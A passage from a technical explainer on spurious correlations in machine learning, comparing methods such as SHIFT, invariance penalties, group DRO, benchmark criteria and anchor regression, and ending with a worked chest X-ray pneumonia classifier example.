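A developer can check part of this without test data. If one factor dominates, the largest singular value of ΔW (the size of its largest part) should be clearly larger than the second. On average, it was 2.3 times as large as the second for medical advice and 2.8 times for finance. Such a gap is evidence for a dominant direction but does not show what the direction means. The researchers could confirm that it was the persona because they already knew which behaviour to look for and had general questions that revealed it.

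### What a person's judgement can replace

SHIFT used a person's decisions about 67 features instead of labelled biographies of female professors and male nurses. The biographies are the better choice when a developer can get even a few of them. SHIFT is useful when such exceptions do not exist or nobody can label them correctly, provided that the features are easier to judge than the examples.

Dictionary features can be hard to judge. In *DECODE* (2026), experts labelling such features sometimes could not name a concept from the examples. For one feature, an expert had to use an automatically generated suggestion, "careful examination of records", and then found several examples that did not fit it. Another expert read the suggestions before the examples and searched for the suggested pattern. A person who expects to find gender features may be influenced in the same way.

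Judging one feature at a time can mislead even when each description is accurate. In another case from *DECODE*, one feature responded only to "state", and a second responded to other words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". The expert noticed the arbitrary division only by comparing the two. In a task like SHIFT, a feature that seems to represent a profession could likewise leave out some members of that profession, and a person who looked at it alone might keep it.

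Karvonen and colleagues replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each feature was related to gender or profession. They adjusted its instructions by comparing its ratings with 60 of their own. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model often failed to recognise features related to a concept. Using a model makes it practical to run SHIFT on many features, but the agreement is modest for such familiar concepts, and any feature the model wrongly rates as relevant stays in the classifier.

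A person also can't judge what the dictionary leaves out. The sparse autoencoders in the original experiment didn't account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activations, and a classifier could rely on a spurious feature in that remainder. Judging features also doesn't provide an estimate of accuracy. Marks and colleagues knew that their classifier had reached 93% because they measured it on a balanced set. In the hard setting, a developer would have only the judgement that the remaining features look relevant.

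The problem is most serious when people can't tell the intended feature from the spurious one. Suppose one classifier labels statements as true or false, and another labels them according to whether well-informed people believe them. The two classifiers agree on every statement that people can reliably check. SHIFT might find an influential feature in each classifier that responds to true statements in the examples, but a person reading those examples would see only statements that people believe. Deciding which feature represents truth could then be as hard as the original problem.

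Some related features might still reveal whether a classifier tracks the truth or what people believe. For example, a classifier would be suspect if its output depended on a feature for the questioner's intelligence. Measurement tampering may similarly be easier to handle. If a classifier is meant to detect whether a diamond is still in its vault but only predicts what a camera will show, it has to represent the camera, and a person could recognise a camera feature without knowing where the diamond is. Another proposal is to interpret features by how they interact with others inside the network, since reading the inputs that activate a feature is itself a way of studying behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that this can separate truth from what people believe.

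## How the assumed shift decides which method is valid

A method can improve a model under one change in the data and harm it under another, even with the same training set. Many methods train a model to satisfy an independence condition. Some require it to predict "waterbird" equally often on land and on water, while others require this only among birds of the same class. These two conditions usually conflict, and which one the core feature satisfies depends on how the label and the spurious feature came to be related.

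### Two causal graphs

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain this with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They want a model whose prediction would stay the same if the spurious feature alone had been different. Ordinary data never contain both versions of the same review or photograph, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that such a model must satisfy and that a developer can check in ordinary data.

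Two simplified graphs, which differ in a single arrow, are enough to show the problem:

$$\text{A:}\quad\text{core feature}\leftarrow\text{label}\leftarrow\text{hidden cause}\rightarrow\text{spurious feature}$$

$$\text{B:}\quad\text{core feature}\rightarrow\text{label}\leftarrow\text{hidden cause}\rightarrow\text{spurious feature}$$

Predicting a film's star rating from a review fits graph A, because the reviewer's opinion determines the words. The film's genre may be a spurious feature if fans of romantic comedies rate all films higher than fans of horror do. Predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful fits graph B, because readers vote after reading the text. Books may attract both more positive reviews and more "helpful" votes than clothes, so a positive tone can predict votes without causing them.

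In graph A, the core and spurious features are related only through the label, so they are independent among examples with the same label. In graph B, they are independent over the whole dataset but related among examples with the same label. For instance, a review that got many votes despite little useful content is more likely to be about a book, and so more likely to be positive.

An invented version of the coloured digits shows the difference in numbers. In both graphs, shape indicates the right label 75% of the time and colour 65%. In graph B, colour always follows the hidden cause. Label 1 has a probability of 90% if shape and the hidden cause both favour it, 60% if only shape does, 40% if only the hidden cause does, and 10% if neither does. The table gives the share of images whose shape indicates label 1:

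| | Graph A | Graph B |
|---|---|---|
| All images whose colour indicates 1 | 57.5% | 50% |
| All images whose colour indicates 0 | 42.5% | 50% |
| Images with label 1 whose colour indicates 1 | 75% | 69% |
| Images with label 1 whose colour indicates 0 | 75% | 86% |

A classifier that uses only shape therefore satisfies the within-label condition in graph A and the overall condition in graph B. It violates the other condition in each graph. If a developer imposes the overall condition on data from graph A, the classifier must predict "1" equally often for both colours. It can do this by discarding information about shape, or by using colour to offset the difference, which makes it depend more on colour.

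Veitch and colleagues impose the conditions with penalties. If f is the model's prediction, z the spurious feature (0 or 1), and D a measure of the distance between two distributions, the penalties are

$$\text{overall:}\quad D\big(P(f\mid z{=}0),\,P(f\mid z{=}1)\big)$$

$$\text{within labels:}\quad \sum_{y} D\big(P(f\mid z{=}0,y),\,P(f\mid z{=}1,y)\big)$$

Experiments on Amazon reviews compared the within-label and overall penalties using the language network BERT. In one experiment, the label was the star rating, as in graph A, and the words "the" and "a" carried marks that predicted it. Swapping the marks changed 1.4% of predictions under the best within-label penalty and 2.8% under the best overall penalty. Strong overall penalties also lowered accuracy. In a second experiment, the label was whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and the spurious feature was the reviewer's sentiment.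 The overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. For helpfulness votes, which follow graph B, only the overall penalty gave good results when the correlation changed.

The graphs also define an uncertainty set, which contains the distributions with the same causal relations and label frequencies. Only the hidden cause or the way examples enter the dataset may differ between them. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, their best invariant model has the lowest worst-case loss over this set. One condition is that each value of the spurious feature occurs with more than one label, which excludes complete correlations. Another is that the parts of the input affected by the spurious feature carry no useful information of their own. For example, if enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, length may predict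 helpfulness everywhere, but a model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore length.

### Why no single condition fits every shift

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend the argument to data with several spurious features. They distinguish four ways in which a feature can relate to the label:

| Relation to the label | Core features are independent of it |
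|---|---|
| None, as with the rotation of a digit | Overall and within each label |
| The label causes it, as in Coloured MNIST | Within each label |
| A hidden cause influences both | Overall |
| Examples enter the dataset depending on both | Within each label |

If the core features themselves differ between environments, the condition has to hold within each environment rather than across the pooled data. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition is valid for all four relations, so an algorithm that always imposes the same one will fail on some dataset. This helps explain why methods that perform better than ERM on one kind of shift often perform worse on another.

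They tested the effect of a wrong condition on small NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, after making the lighting depend on the category of the toy. The correlation changed in the test environment. ERM scored 65.5%, and their method gave these accuracies with different conditions:

| Core features must be independent of lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
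| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

Only the last condition is correct, because each environment showed different toys. On a version of MNIST whose environments had the same mix of digits, adding the environment raised the result only from 69.7% to 70.4%.

Even the worst condition beat ERM, but this doesn't show that any penalty is better than none, because Kaur and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty with validation data from the test distribution. With a wrong condition, accuracy fell below 40% as the penalty grew, whereas accuracy with the correct condition was much less sensitive to the penalty's strength. A developer without test data would not have known how strong to make the penalty. In another test, the lighting and the camera angle both changed, and only the lighting depended on the category. Exchanging the roles of the two features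 lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 65.1%.

Independence tests on data from several environments can identify the relation in some restricted cases, but in general a person has to supply it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid this by training with three candidate conditions at once and shifting weight towards the one that the model can satisfy while still predicting well. On Coloured MNIST, their method beat methods with a fixed condition. The developer no longer has to name the causal graph, but the method assumes that the training environments differ in enough ways to distinguish the candidates, and that environments act through hidden causes without directly changing the relation between inputs and labels.

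### When the list of shortcuts is incomplete

A developer may understand one spurious feature perfectly and miss another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study this case in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each picture shows a car on an urban or rural background with an object such as a fireplug or a cow beside it. The label is the type of car, either urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a truck). In training, background and object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

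They trained ResNet50 with group labels for both features or for only one. The table converts their reported drops into accuracies. The first column uses the training proportions, and the last method is their own:

| | Average | Only background mismatched | Only object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, both labelled | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
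| Group DRO, background labelled | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling, both labelled | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling, background labelled | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When only the background is labelled, group DRO does 17 points worse than ERM if only the object is mismatched. Balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as the easiest cue to use instead, which Li and colleagues compare to a game of whack-a-mole.

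Incomplete labels can also help. When both features are mismatched, group DRO with background labels is 11 points better than ERM. Choosing between these two models therefore requires knowing which kind of mismatch is more likely when the model is used. Full labels have a drawback too, because subsampling all eight groups to the size of the smallest leaves only 1% of the training images.

Methods that infer the groups had the same problem. After one pass through the data, ERM relied mainly on the background, and after two it relied about equally on the background and the object. Just Train Twice therefore increased reliance on the object if its first network trained for one pass, and on the background if it trained for two.

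Last Layer Ensemble needs no group labels, but the developer has to name both features and be able to alter them. The method swaps backgrounds and objects between images, trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, and learns how much weight to give each layer on a new input. It can't protect against a feature that nobody has named. Li and colleagues found such a feature in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the validation images lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures, a remedy for another shortcut, increased the watermark's effect on the carton class.

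Training on many known spurious correlations may help with unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested them on types of spurious correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. A larger share of spurious examples in fine-tuning improved accuracy on these types but lowered it on ordinary images.

Hospitals may record dozens of facts about each patient, and balancing all of them would leave most groups empty. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, keep a fact only if it passes two tests: it must be related to the label once all the other facts are known, and the image must contain information about it once the label and the other facts are known. In their example, photographs of the retina show signs of diabetic eye disease, and the type of camera can pass both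 tests. A high-sugar diet causes the disease but probably leaves no separate mark on the image, so the developer can ignore it. The tests assume that disease and shortcuts cause the image, as in graph A, and they can only select from recorded facts.

Even when the spurious feature is known, a method may remove other features along with it. One common technique trains a linear classifier to predict the spurious feature from a network's internal features, then deletes the direction this classifier uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that if profession and gender are correlated, a classifier for gender may also use profession, even when the gender features alone would be enough for perfect accuracy. Deleting its direction then damages the core feature, profession. In their experiments, stronger correlations led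 to more damage, until the main classifier was no more accurate than random guessing.

### Choosing a method from benchmarks

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that which method performs best depends heavily on the benchmark, so a developer who simply picks the method with the best published results may choose badly. In results from *Change is Hard*, methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++, a set of objects in varied contexts. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

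They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

For the third criterion, they measure how much harder the spurious correlation makes a task:

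$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst test group}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst test group}\mid\text{ERM model})}$$

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on small groups. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.15 for MultiNLI. Of the eight existing benchmarks examined, a set of ImageNet pictures with varied backgrounds met none of the criteria, and MultiNLI failed the third criterion.

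They advise calculating K for a new dataset, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that does best there. This gave the best or joint best worst-group accuracy on five of eight test datasets, but the gains were mostly small, and on MetaShift following the advice lowered accuracy by almost eight points. Averaged over the eight datasets, the advice gives 71.8%, compared with 72.3% for using one resampling method everywhere and 71.5% for using group DRO everywhere. There is better support for leaving out invalid benchmarks than for choosing among the valid ones by K.

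A developer also cannot calculate K when the shift is unknown, because the formula requires a worst test group and the reweighted model requires group labels. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that K depends on these labels. They also chose every model by worst-group validation accuracy, so their rankings apply to developers who have group labels.

A developer can still use K by guessing which feature's relation to the label might change. If they suspect the background, they can annotate it in part of the data, collect some exceptions, and estimate how much trouble the background would cause if that relation changed. The estimate doesn't show whether the relation will change, and it doesn't cover features they do not suspect. How the labels were produced may be a better basis for comparing datasets. For example, a dataset in which experts label photographs by looking at them may be a poor guide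 to one in which the labels come from laboratory tests, even if both have the same K.

### How far the data shift

Benchmarks can also mislead when their shifts are the right kind but differ in strength from those the model will face. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) trained networks with ERM and more than 20 other methods and tested them on handwritten digits with ten levels of added noise. The networks that did best at one level could lose more than 10% of their accuracy under slightly stronger noise. Training on strong shifts didn't always protect against mild ones either. Networks trained on upright and strongly rotated digits could do worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained on upright digits alone.

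The coloured digits have a similar threshold, which is the point where colour becomes less reliable than shape. If colour's accuracy fell only from 90% to 80% in a benchmark, the model that relies on this spurious feature would still score higher.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks have test sets in which the spurious correlations do not change in a harmful way. On these benchmarks, models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on the test distribution, a pattern called "accuracy on the line", and ERM often does best. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the choice of test sets, so they don't take it as evidence that spurious correlations seldom matter in practice. Such benchmarks can't be used to test whether a method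 would help if the correlations did change harmfully.

Averages can also hide harmful changes. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing test sets for subsets in which "accuracy on the line" breaks down, and found them across widely used benchmarks. A search like this can turn up odd subsets by chance, but the examples in these subsets shared recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

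*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models' results on several shifted test sets for the same task. A model that is better overall tends to do better on all of them, so the analysis first controlled for accuracy on ordinary test data. For OLMo2, an open language model, no clear relation remained between results on the different shifted test sets, so good results on one are weak evidence about another.

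### Protection against a bounded shift

Instead of predicting the shift, a developer can assume a limit on its size. The uncertainty set is then a "ball" of distributions Q that lie within a distance ρ of the training distribution P:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\{Q: D(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho\}$$

A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. In the digit example, a ball with ρ = 0.092 is just large enough to include distributions in which colour's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%. It also includes distributions in which shape's accuracy falls from 75% to 55%. Colour therefore has the higher worst-case accuracy over the ball, and it also has the higher accuracy in training.

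The worst distribution in the ball moves weight from examples the model gets right to those it gets wrong. For any given radius, how far this can raise the error depends only on the model's error rate in training. A model with fewer training errors therefore never has a higher worst-case error, and the ball gives no reason to prefer shape over colour. Other losses can change the ranking, but a change in colour and a change in shape still count as equally plausible within the ball.

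To protect against a particular kind of change, developers need a set of possible test distributions that includes larger changes of that kind. One option is to measure distance by how much the inputs have to change, counting recolouring a digit as a small change and redrawing it as a large one. Group DRO keeps the appearance of each group fixed and lets the groups' proportions vary without limit. Kim and colleagues centre their set on unlabelled test inputs, which brings it closer to the actual test distribution.

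Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues proposed, uses differences already present in the training data to choose the direction. Suppose a scanner reading equals the severity of a disease plus an offset that depends on the hospital. Severity and offset are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in training. The developer predicts severity as b times the reading. If the offsets have variance v at the hospitals where the model will run, the expected squared error is

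$$(1-b)^2+b^2v$$

With the hospital as the anchor, the method minimises (1 − b)² + γb², which gives b = 1/(1 + γ). The errors are then:

| | v = 1, as in training | v = 9 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (least squares, b = 0.5) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| γ = 9 (b = 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Ignore the reading (b = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Protecting the model against offsets three times as large (v = 9) raises its error from 0.50 to 0.82 if the offsets don't change. If they become ten times as large (v = 100), even the protected model does worse than one that ignores the reading. The method protects only against the kind of differences between hospitals that the anchor records, not against a change in how severity itself relates to the reading.

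### Which methods are valid with which knowledge

The table matches methods to what the developer knows. A method counts as valid if its reasoning holds under the assumption in the third column.

| What the developer knows | Valid methods | What they assume | How they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled test data | Training on it, last-layer retraining, model selection | The sample represents every place of use | Other sites differ, or rare groups have too few labels |
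| Group labels | Subsampling, reweighting, group DRO, last-layer retraining | Only group proportions change, and the list of spurious features is complete | The model turns to an unlisted shortcut, or some groups are empty |
| The spurious feature's values and its causal relation to the label | A matching independence penalty | The causal graph is right | The penalty removes core information or increases reliance on the feature |
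| Several environments | IRM and similar methods | Every correlation that will change already varies, and the core relation is stable | A shortcut is constant in training, or there are too few environments |
| A limit on the shift | Anchor regression, other bounded sets | The shift has the assumed direction and size | The shift is larger or of another kind, and average accuracy falls if there is none |
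| Unlabelled test inputs and the groups or environments in training | Re-estimating group proportions, Stable Feature Boosting | The core relation, or each group's appearance, is unchanged | The adapted model relies on the wrong feature |
| Unlabelled test inputs and a few labels for them | Diversification, then a choice between models | One of the models uses the core feature | The inputs contain too few conflicts |
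| Which changes leave the label the same | Edited images, matched pairs | The changes cover the shortcut and spare the core feature | Other shortcuts remain |
| One pooled training set with exceptions | Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, environment inference | The spurious feature is easier to learn | The method suppresses the core feature or emphasises wrong labels |
| A complete correlation and a person who can recognise the core feature | SHIFT, counterexamples that a teacher labels | The model separates the two features, or a generator can | The person can't tell the features apart |
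| Only inputs and labels, with no further assumption | None in general | – | The same data can fit opposite rules |

### One hospital classifier

Suppose a developer has trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from five hospitals. Very ill patients are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, so signs of that machine predict pneumonia.

**The classifier will run at one known hospital, which can label 300 X-rays.** The developer should use these labels to retrain the last layer or to choose between models, keeping some for a final test. A random sample may be a poor choice. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and 80% of those were X-rayed with the portable machine, only about six of the 300 images would show pneumonia on the fixed machine. Image files usually record the machine, so the developer can ask for more X-rays from the fixed one. The result would hold for this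 hospital, but the developer would need to recheck it after the hospital buys new equipment.

**The developer knows that the portable machine is the problem, but has no data from the new hospitals.** The image files record the machine type, so group labels take little work to obtain and the developer can use group DRO or subsampling. Either is reasonable if the images in each group will look the same at the new hospitals and only the use of the machines will differ. The tests by Zheng and Makar can help find other recorded facts that matter, such as the patient's sex. The model could still learn a shortcut from a tube or a metal marker that no record mentions.

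An independence penalty would need more care, because the right one depends on how the images were labelled. If the label comes from a laboratory test, the disease causes both the label and the signs in the image, as in graph A, and the within-label penalty seems right. If radiologists assigned the labels by looking at the images, the signs cause the label. If one ward also uses the portable machine more and its radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily, the situation matches graph B, which calls for the overall penalty. In both cases, pneumonia patients X-rayed in bed are sicker and show stronger signs of the disease, so the core feature differs between machines even within a label. Either penalty could then remove useful information about severity.

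**The developer doesn't know what will change or where the classifier will run.** Comparing the five hospitals can reveal some shortcuts, but at most four independent spurious features, according to Rosenfeld and colleagues. It will also miss the portable machine if all five hospitals use it in the same way. The developer can train classifiers with ERM and an invariance method, leaving out one hospital at a time, and look at the worst of the five results as well as the average. This tests how well each classifier handles differences like those among the five hospitals, but none of the methods in the table guarantees accuracy at a sixth hospital that differs in some other way. The developer could run the classifier there without letting it influence treatment until doctors have confirmed enough diagnoses to measure its accuracy separately for each machine.
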